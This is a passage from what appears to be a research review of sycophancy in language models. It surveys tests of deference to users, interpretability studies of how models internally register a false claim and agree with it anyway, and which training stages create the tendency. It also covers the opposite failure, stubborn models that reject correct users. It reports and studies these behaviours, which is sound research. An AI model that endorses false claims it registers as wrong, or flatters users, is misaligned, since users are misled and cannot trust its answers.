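The Bayesian test that Atwell and colleagues proposed in 2025 compares a model's shift with this ideal one. Suppose a model's confidence falls from 80% to 40% after a user objects. If the user is right 70% of the time, it should have fallen only to 63%, so the model moved 23 points too far and was sycophantic. If the user is right 90% of the time, it should have fallen to 31%, so the model moved 9 points too little and was slightly stubborn. Counting changed answers would not distinguish the two cases. Kumaran and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, with an artificial adviser in place of a user,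 and found that Gemma moved 2.58 times as far as it should have.

### Stubborn models and fair tests

A model that defers sensibly can look worse than one that never defers. Suppose a model answers 200 two-option questions and is right 80% of the time. The user is right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 90% on the other half, and the user's errors are independent of the model's. Only the model is right on 32 questions, and only the user is right on another 32.

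| Model's policy | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers put right | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 160 of 200 |
| Always defers | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 160 of 200 |
| Defers only to the more reliable users | 8 of 32 | 18 of 32 | 170 of 200 |

A test with only mistaken users would measure just the first column of results. It would give the stubborn model a perfect score and the most accurate model a sycophancy rate of 25%, even though no model could have been more accurate with the same information. The stubborn model and the one that always defers are equally accurate overall, and only a test that includes correct users can show how much accuracy the stubborn model loses by rejecting true claims.

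A fair test needs both users who are right and users who are wrong, making their claims in the same words and with the same insistence. It also has to record whether the model's first answer was correct, because the same later reply can be a different failure depending on that first answer.

| | Model was right at first | Model was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | Giving in is sycophantic | Agreeing may only reflect ignorance |
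| User is right | Changing the answer is contrarian | Holding on is stubborn |

The proportion of users in a test who are wrong also matters, because a model can do well by contradicting everyone if 95% are wrong, or by agreeing with everyone if 95% are right. A test should also vary the evidence, for instance by having some users merely repeat themselves while others cite a source. Otherwise it can't distinguish a model that weighs reasons from one that gives in at a fixed rate.

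*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can damage a model's ability to revise its answers when it should. Researchers have measured this harm directly less often than they have measured sycophancy, but some earlier results point to it. For example, Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce reward models' agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as weaker agreement with correct ones. An assistant trained on those models' scores could inherit this overcorrection.

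The DeBERTa reward model in the same study often rejected users' correct suggestions. It comes closest to being contrarian, although instability is the likelier explanation. Most of the changes Fanous and colleagues recorded were from a wrong answer to a right one, and a model trained to hold every position would have made none of those corrections.

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma showed a more ordinary kind of stubbornness by sticking to answers it could see. But no one had trained it specifically to resist users, so the experiment doesn't show what such training does.

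The studies of approval and warmth don't show whether a model would also disagree with users who are right. Every forum post that Cheng and colleagues used came from someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so a model that condemned everybody would have scored perfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones, but the only user beliefs they added to their questions were false.

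## What happens inside a model that yields

Tests of a model's answers can't show why it gave in. A model that replies "You're right, Australia's capital is Sydney" may have processed the user's claim like any true statement, or some part of the model may have marked the claim as false without changing the reply. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, calls these possibilities "blind agreement" and "registered-but-overridden". In the first case, training has to teach the model to detect false claims in a user's message, while in the second it only has to give an existing signal more influence over the answer.

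### Tools for looking inside a model

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each word as a list of numbers called activations. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the list has 8,192 numbers. Each layer adds to these numbers, and their final values determine the next word. Attention heads make some of these additions by copying information from earlier words to the current position.

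Researchers can find a direction in these activations by comparing averages. For example, they can run a model on many prompts in which a user claims something false and on many in which the claim is true, and then subtract:

$$w = \text{mean activations for false claims} - \text{mean activations for true claims}$$

If each word had only two numbers, false claims might average (3, 1) and true claims (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

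A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random false claim above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction that separated true from false with 85% to 100% accuracy across many kinds of statement. Pushing an 8-billion-parameter Llama along such a direction lowered the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.07 on average, although the researchers had thought this might make correct answers more likely. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds by 0.05, also a small effect.

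Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs. If the model's answers change, the direction can influence them, although the amount added may be much larger than anything that occurs in normal use.

Ablation switches off part of a model's computation. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average, or remove a direction from the activations, which in the two-number example means setting the first number to zero. If the model then agrees about Sydney more often, the ablated part had been making agreement less likely. If nothing changes, the part may still matter, because other components may be able to do the same job.

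In patching, researchers save activations from a run in which nobody mentions Sydney and insert them into a run in which the user does. If the answer returns to Canberra, the patched component carried at least part of the claim's effect. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used a form of patching to find the 64 heads that most affected how a model responds to challenges such as "I don't think that's right", and checked their role with ablation.

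### Where the user's claim changes the answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which a user's opinion takes effect. They tested seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions with and without a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong. With the line added, the models chose the user's answer on an average of 63.7% of all questions, including those they got wrong without it. Random guessing would match the user's answer 25% of the time.

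Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the model's answer from layer to layer. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, showing which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the first ten layers favored no option. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favor the correct answer if the user hadn't suggested one, and the user's answer if they had.

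When the prompt included the user's opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead at any layer. This doesn't fit the word "overridden", which suggests that the model first settles on the truth and then abandons it. In the Canberra example, the model would settle on Sydney without first settling on Canberra. However, the logit lens only detects information in a form that the output step can already use, so it could miss a signal that the claim is false.

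Wang and colleagues also patched activations between the two kinds of run. In Llama, inserting activations from the plain run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They patched at layer 32, the last layer, where the activations almost completely determine the answer, so the result is weak evidence about where sycophancy begins.

Claimed expertise had little effect, as presenting the user as a beginner or an authority changed each model's sycophancy rate by at most 4.4%. By comparison, "I believe" produced rates 13.6% higher on average than "they believe". Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't represent expertise internally, because the average activations for intermediate and advanced users pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.997, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But a probe can sometimes detect a property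 that barely affects the averages, so the models may still represent expertise.

### Heads that mark a claim as false

Pandey looked for a signal of the error inside twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two tasks with different trivia questions. In one task, a user stated an answer and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judged whether a statement was true or false, with no user endorsing it. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between true and false answers.

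Mostly the same heads responded strongly in both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 in one task were also in the top 15 in the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap between the two tasks' top heads ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. These error-detecting heads carry a signal that a statement is false, whether or not a user endorses it. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the connections between heads also had similar effects in the two tasks, with correlations above 0.97.

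Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B by setting their output to zero. The model's agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on isolated statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). So in this model, the heads help it resist the user's false claims. Oddly, silencing the heads that respond most to false statements didn't make the model worse at judging them. Other components may supply enough of the signal when there is no user to contradict.

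The heads don't have this effect in every model. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every false claim in the test, silencing them reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. After Pandey switched off all the heads in Gemma-2-2B, restoring two error-detecting heads produced 58% agreement, compared with 32% for the intact model on the same test. A head's effect seems to depend on the components that use its output, so the same head can help a model resist false claims in one setting and agree with them in another.

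Qwen3-8B also provides the most direct evidence that a model can detect an error and agree anyway. It accepted every false claim, yet a probe trained on its activations for users' claims distinguished true from false isolated statements with an AUROC of 0.85. In models that rejected some false claims, the probe's signal might come mainly from the claims they rejected. However, Qwen3-8B's own accuracy on isolated statements was 50%, no better than guessing. A model that answered "yes" and "true" to everything would also accept every false claim and score 50% on isolated statements, so Qwen3-8B's agreement may have little to do with the user.

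Removing a direction gave a more consistent result than silencing heads. Pandey computed the direction that separates users' false claims from their true ones and removed it from the activations. Agreement with false claims rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and from 3.5% to about 30.5% in Llama-3.3-70B. These increases would be expected if the models use the signal to resist false claims and tend to agree without it.

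In the largest Llama models, the error-detecting heads are not necessary for resisting false claims. Pandey replaced the output of all 57 such heads in Llama-3.1-70B with its average, which affected agreement no more than ablating random heads did. Pandey suggests that other heads may compensate, since the model has 5,120. But patching the 57 heads recovered only about 13% of the difference between the runs with true and false claims, so much of the signal may pass through other components even when no heads are ablated.

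Models process agreement with opinions differently from agreement with false facts. For claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", many of the same heads responded strongly in the five models tested, but their output pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the one for false facts (a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14). Silencing the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B slightly more likely to agree with opinions and Llama-3.3-70B slightly less likely. Evidence about how models process false facts therefore may not apply to tests of political or philosophical agreement.

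The mechanism that turns a detected error into agreement is harder to find. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey switched off 16 feed-forward blocks, the parts of the layers that process each word's activations without copying from other words. Removing the block at layer 70 made agreement less likely, while removing those at layers 62 and 78 made it much more likely. The late layers thus both promote and suppress agreement, and the experiment did not find a single component responsible for overriding the detected error.

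### One mechanism or several

If one mechanism produced every form of sycophancy, changing it should change them all. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple facts and arithmetic that the model knew. In one example, the user believed that 18 − 12 was 5. For each behavior, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations without the behavior from its average activations with it.

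In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general at first and distinguish between the two kinds later. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

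Steering also affected the behaviors separately. Pushing Qwen3-30B along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average, while neither of the other two behaviors changed by more than about 1 point on average. The results were similar in a smaller Qwen model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Reducing a model's flattery may therefore leave it just as willing to endorse a false claim.

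One weakness of this experiment is that the unsteered Qwen model almost never agreed with the false claims, so few of the examples used to find the direction for false agreement can have come from its own mistakes. That direction may partly represent the presence of a false statement in a reply rather than the process that makes a model give in. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried harder questions, on which the model agreed with users' misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering was still selective on these questions, but less so. When users pressed a false belief over several messages, steering toward false agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a message earlier on average.

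Models may agree with false claims through several mechanisms. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tries to divide this agreement into subtypes, which it says earlier studies had not attempted.

Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe that detects other falsehoods also detects sycophantic answers. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one type generally worked on the others. But it did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on answers that the model had changed to match a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics.

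That result is evidence against the idea that models represent their sycophantic answers as false in the same way as any other falsehood. The information is still present, because a probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic answers, performed well on every one. The user may also have sometimes persuaded the model. If a claimed doctorate led it to treat the new answer as more likely to be correct, a truth probe would have had no falsehood to detect.

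*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared directions in Gemma-3 for truthfulness and for yielding to pushback, and also found limited overlap. The two directions had an average cosine of −0.22 and shared 32% of their 32 most important heads. Steering toward truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning correct answers when users pushed back. Steering against sycophancy made it abandon far fewer correct answers, with little effect on accuracy. These different effects are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than the angle between the directions.

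Shared heads and separate directions can coexist because one head can write many different outputs. Pandey ranked heads by the size of the change in their output, regardless of direction. In the two-number example, a false fact might change a head's output by (3, 0) and an opinion by (0, 3). Both changes have size 3, so the head ranks equally high for both, but their cosine is 0. The changes for users' factual claims and isolated statements were more alike, with average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 across the top heads of six models, though five of the models had at least one top head with a negative cosine.

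The disagreement about probes is harder to resolve. Pandey's probes transferred from users' claims to isolated statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in the smallest model. Pandey suggests that Ying and colleagues got worse results because their probes relied on features specific to each task, which a simple difference between averages would avoid. But Pandey's successful probes were also trained classifiers that used the full activations, so this can't be the whole explanation.

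More likely, the two sets of probes measured different things. Pandey's probes used activations at the end of the user's message to predict whether the user was wrong, while Ying and colleagues' probes used activations for the model's own answer to predict whether that answer was a lie. A model could carry a signal that the user is wrong and then answer without representing its own answer as false. Applying both sets of probes to the same conversations would help test this.

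### Stated answers and bare challenges

The kind of pressure may also explain part of the disagreement. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared users who name a wrong answer with users who only ask "Are you sure?" It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that each model answered correctly until the user applied pressure.

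They first had to separate the effect of the user's opinion from the ordinary process of producing an answer, so they used a control in which the answer changes without any pressure from the user. For example, swapping the labels on "(A) Canberra" and "(B) Sydney" should make a model that knows Australia's capital switch from A to B.

Chen and colleagues patched activations from the original run into the run with the user's opinion and into the run with swapped letters, one layer at a time. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

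$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{gap after patching} - \text{gap before patching}}{\text{gap in the original run} - \text{gap before patching}}$$

The gap is the original answer's lead over the new one in log-odds. If the gap was 2 in the original run, −1 under pressure and 0.5 after patching, then patching recovered 1.5 of the 3 lost, or 50%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, patching restored the answer in the swapped-letters run only from layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. In the run with the user's opinion, recovery began around layer 12. The opinion therefore takes effect before the model retrieves its answer, and it biases the retrieval. This would explain why Wang and colleagues never saw the correct answer take a strong lead.

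A small group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. A probe could read the user's suggested answer from these "opinion heads" much better than the correct answer. The test used only questions on which the model had yielded, so the sycophancy rate started at 100%. Patching four heads reduced it to 13.5% in Llama. The opinion was spread more widely in the other models, where patching ten heads left a rate of 18.6% in Mistral 7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

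Eight of Llama's ten most important early heads were the same as in the original test in each of three variations: when the questions had no lettered options, when the user suggested a wrong answer after the model had given the right one, and when the user only described an answer, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for "hydrogen". The heads therefore do more than copy the user's words. Moving these early heads' output into an unrelated question had only about a fifth of the effect of moving the output of the later heads that retrieve answers. Chen and colleagues infer that opinion heads point to the option the user prefers, and that later heads turn this into an answer.

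When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer after the challenge, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. The difference makes sense because a bare challenge offers no alternative answer for the opinion heads to point to. The finding comes from Llama and Mistral, because Gemma-2-9B changed its answer after a bare challenge on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly, which left too few cases to study.

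A remedy that targets only the opinion heads could therefore leave a model vulnerable to bare challenges. The difference may also help explain why *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found less overlap than Pandey did. That paper studied pushback that named no answer, while the users in Pandey's prompts always stated one.

Opinion heads and error-detecting heads seem to have different functions. Silencing opinion heads makes models yield less, while silencing error-detecting heads made Gemma-2-2B yield more. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without a user's opinion, which identifies heads that pass on what the user thinks. Pandey compared false opinions with true ones. Heads that pass on any opinion would respond to both, so this comparison would mostly identify heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues similarly say that Pandey's heads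 probably reflect truthfulness, not opinion.

The two results suggest that a model told that Australia's capital is Sydney may carry both the user's preference and a signal that the claim is wrong, and that its answer depends on which has more influence. Neither study traced both groups of heads on the same prompts, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Models that reason before answering

These experiments mostly test models that answer immediately. Wang and colleagues asked for a single letter, and Chen and colleagues began the model's reply with the words "I believe the answer is (". Many assistants now write out their reasoning first, and each sentence influences those that follow. A user's claim can therefore affect the reasoning at many points before the answer, so sycophancy could build up gradually.

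For instance, suppose a model starts with a log-odds lead of 2.3 for Canberra over Sydney, and each sentence that argues for the user's view reduces the lead by 0.3. No single sentence would be enough to change the answer, but after eight of them Sydney would be slightly ahead. Reasoning could also strengthen the correct answer, for example if the model recalls that Australia's Parliament meets in Canberra. Measurements taken only before the reasoning starts would miss both effects. Researchers could instead stop the model after each sentence, make it choose an answer, and use patching to test how much of the change comes directly from the user's message and how much from the model's own reasoning.

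## Which training stages produce the tendency

Researchers who explain sycophancy usually attribute it to preference training. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, reward models learn this preference, and training the language model to score well on them can amplify it. Some evidence supports each step, but together this evidence shows only that preference training can make a model more sycophantic. To measure how much it contributes, researchers have to test the same model after each stage of training.

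Early tests gave conflicting evidence on whether preference training causes sycophancy, as Yao and colleagues recount. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more. It grew with model size, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased it further. That year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy in them, but clear sycophancy in OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models.

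### Three models measured after every stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows three models whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every training stage: SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI. The factual test is a version of SycEval, in which a language model disputes the tested model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The score is the rate at which the tested model changes correct answers to incorrect ones. The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' questions, and its score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures broader behaviors, such as validating users and giving them evasive advice.

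| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
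| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in another four and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was an increase of 0.3 points. Every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training.

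The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training, because a model with no leaning would score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that baseline after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so SFT accounts for 83% of the 42.0 points. Most of the increase during preference training came from philosophy questions, on which SFT had changed little.

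The base models' scores are harder to interpret. Base models write more malformed replies, and a checkpoint can only abandon answers it first got right, but each checkpoint gets different questions right. On the factual test, all three models score as less sycophantic after SFT than as base models. However, SmolLM3 also went through mid-training before SFT, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, better selection of text. Its score was 24.5% after that stage, and SFT then more than doubled it.

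A lower score after SFT also doesn't mean that users influence the model less. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, including Tülu 3, and found that post-training (everything after pretraining) multiplied the log-odds margin in favor of a model's own answer by about two to twenty. A user who shifts the log-odds by the same amount therefore changes fewer answers.

### Why preference training can change so little

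These results are compatible with the theory of amplification by Shapira and colleagues, in which agreement can rise or fall depending on which answers the reward favors. They found that agreement had the higher average reward on only a minority of prompts, so one would expect roughly this mix of small rises and falls. The theory starts from the tendency the model already has before preference training and doesn't explain where it came from.

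Some tests also left little room for an increase. Multiplying the odds of agreement by 2.72, as in the earlier Sydney example, would raise SmolLM3's agreement rate on the opinion test only from 91.8% to 96.8%.

But the factual scores after SFT were between 51% and 61%, so they had plenty of room to rise. The same multiplier would have raised Tülu 3's score from 50.9% to 74%, but it fell to 45.1%. Either Tülu 3's preference data favored correcting users on such questions, or the model became firmer for some other reason. A developer with different preference data could get the opposite result. Blank and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Yao and colleagues, found that the tendency to give in when users push back grew mainly at the preference stage.

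### What the training data contain

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also searched the training data for a source of the tendency. It used 450 opinion questions to find a direction for agreement in each model's activations, then measured how far the responses in each training dataset pointed along that direction.

Preference data scored the same as SFT data in SmolLM3, higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. In each model, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

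Preference training depends on the difference between the preferred and the rejected response, so average scores are a poor measure of what it teaches. If every preferred response agreed with the user and every rejected one corrected them, the average score would be unremarkable, but training would push the model strongly toward agreement. The researchers found that preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three models. The preference data therefore favored this direction, even if the effect on behavior was small.

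It is also unclear what the direction represents. The highest-scoring datasets tend to contain personas, named individuals and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may partly reflect a personal, friendly style, because the questions used to find it begin with users describing themselves. In steering tests, adding the direction roughly doubled the sycophancy ratings that a language model gave to SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 on 20 open-ended prompts, which supports a link with sycophancy in those models. In OLMo 3, adding it raised the rating only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100, although subtracting it lowered the rating to 16.2.

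Language models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. An assistant could therefore learn agreeable habits during SFT from the outputs of a model that had them only because raters rewarded them. Tests on the assistant would correctly show that the change happened during SFT, but the other model's preference training would be part of the cause.

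### Base models under pressure

If preference training created the tendency, base models should resist pressure better than the assistants made from them. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested this in four model families, using only questions that both the base model and the assistant answered correctly with a probability above 80%. In most of the experiments, three other language models argued for the same wrong answer.

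The base model gave in at least as often as the assistant in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Mistral models, and the base model still gave in on 58% and 96% of questions in those comparisons. Post-training helped Qwen the most. When the researchers presented the other models' arguments as Qwen's own earlier messages, the base model gave in on 92.0% of questions and the assistant on 37.9%.

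A panel of models that all argue for the same answer differs from a user who insists, because independent advisers who agree are often right and a model could reasonably give their agreement some weight. The comparison covers only the start and end of post-training, so it would not show an increase in the tendency during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that a later stage reversed.

Yao and colleagues tested the case of a single claim more directly and found that the training stage responsible depends on when the claim appears. All four base models in their main experiments moved toward a wrong answer suggested before they had answered. The models also moved further for some sources than for others, for example further for a professor than for a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons between pairs of suggestions, the base model and the released assistant moved further for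 the same suggestion. However, mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so much of the shift is a simple response to the option's letter appearing in the text.

The tendency to give in to pushback after an answer emerged differently in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even among answers given with similar confidence. This increase was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest after SFT and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it rose at every stage.

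Assistants were even more vulnerable when the user's reply named a wrong answer. Post-trained models switched to that answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. This helps explain the early disagreement, because the studies that found sycophancy in base models mostly put the user's opinion in the first prompt.

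A larger study, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), found a less clear division between the two behaviors. The researchers tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each model a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and wrote the model's first verdict for it. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

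In most lineages, models began giving in to disagreement before post-training. For OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion added 24 percentage points to the rate of changed verdicts at the end of the first pretraining stage. It added 59 points only 2,000 training steps later, after the developers had introduced data that included instructions and responses. For Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, the effect remained low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data used in a stage may therefore matter more than the stage's name. A base model trained on many assistant-style exchanges can pick up an assistant's habits before post-training.

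These measurements concern moral judgments and count changes from a wrong verdict to a right one as well as the reverse, so they don't isolate sycophancy in the narrow sense. Average rates hide how much the models changed. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base to final model was only 11 points, up or down, but the questions on which a model gave in changed a great deal.

For example, Nous Research's Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant were both built on the Llama 3.1 8B base. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would move each final model most, after accounting for its behavior without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from another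 assistant built on the same base removed 19%. Preference training can therefore help determine which false claims a model accepts, even when it barely changes the average rate.

### Chat format and 200 examples

Base models are hard to compare with assistants because assistants normally receive conversations in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and a base model may have rarely seen those markers. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested six base models and the assistants built from them on multiple-choice questions, each with a cue toward a wrong option. They ran the test in both chat format and plain text.

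The table covers only questions that both versions of the model answered correctly without the cue. It gives the share of these on which the cue changed the answer to the wrong option.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, assistant | Chat format, base | Chat format, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
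| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, post-training seems to create a strong tendency to follow cues in four of the six models. In plain text, the increase disappears or reverses in three of those four. The fourth, OLMo 2, still shows an increase, but it is not statistically significant when measured from the answers the model writes instead of the probabilities it gives to each answer letter. Four of the base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers for a cue to change.

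Yao and colleagues also ran base models in chat format and found that the format neither created nor removed the behavior. They started the model's reply with "Answer:", which probably made the task recognizable to a base model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* avoids part of the problem by giving base models a plain question-and-answer prompt for ELEPHANT. Its comparison between SFT and preference training doesn't depend on base models.

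To find the mechanism, Gupta and colleagues then used four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example in the prompt that answered the same question incorrectly. For each model, they selected eight attention heads and replaced their output with their output from the prompt without the cue. Pooled over the four kinds of cue, this reversed 92% of the answers the cues had changed in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen2.5 14B the effect was more spread out, and eight heads reversed 44%.

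A model that follows an irrelevant fact isn't deferring to a person, because the fact isn't attributed to anyone. If the same attention heads respond to such a fact and to a user's suggestion, some apparent sycophancy may be part of a general tendency to follow hints, which a model could learn without any rater's approval.

To test whether post-training had built this behavior into the heads, the researchers took the weights that determine what six of the relevant heads attend to and output, and copied them from the Llama 3.1 base into Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. The model then chose the cued option on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before. The heads still received input from other layers that SFT had changed, so this result rules out only changes to the copied weights as the cause.

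Very little training was enough to produce the tendency in chat format. The researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, then tested it on 400 questions where Meta's assistant had followed a cue. The base model had chosen the cued option on about a fifth of such prompts. After training, it did so on 86% to 94%, depending on which 200 examples were used. Tülu 3's SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Patching the same eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the changes from correct answers to the cued option.

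Training on just 200 programming examples raised the share to between 81% and 91%. Such examples are unlikely to teach a model to defer to mistaken users, so agreeable responses in the SFT data cannot fully explain the tendency. More likely, the training taught the model to answer questions in chat format, and its existing habit of following cues carried over to those answers. However, without a cue, the briefly trained model answered only about half of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full SFT model.

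A base model can pick up some of this tendency from its prompt. The researchers put eight ordinary exchanges before each question, formatted either as chat turns or as plain questions and answers. Without a cue, the model answered 41 prompts correctly in both formats. Adding a cue changed 46% of those answers in the chat format and none in the plain format. The comparison was unplanned and covers only 11 distinct questions, but it suggests that the conversational format matters.

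These findings apply best to multiple-choice tests. When the models wrote free-form answers to trivia questions, patching the corresponding heads reversed only 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching random heads in Llama reversed almost as many.

### Why the tendency grows after RLVR

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, sycophancy scores rose from preference training to the final RLVR model in five of six comparisons, even though raters' preference for agreement should not influence RLVR. Most of the increases were small. Tülu 3's scores rose by 0.6 points on the factual test, 1.5 on opinions and 0.3 on ELEPHANT. OLMo 3's scores rose by 4.1 points on the factual test and 11.7 on opinions, but fell by 1.1 on ELEPHANT.

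Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with different tests. They measured how many percentage points a cue adds to the probability of the wrong option, which also captures influence too weak to change the answer. This effect grew from the DPO checkpoint to the final reinforcement learning checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

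With mildly worded user suggestions, the increase was 7.5 points in Tülu 3 8B, 7.4 in OLMo 2 7B, 1.5 in OLMo 2 13B and 3.1 in OLMo 2 32B. Tülu 3 70B was the exception, with no change in the effect. But reinforcement learning had altered its weights 45 times less than those of Tülu 3 8B, so this result is weak evidence about whether larger models are immune.

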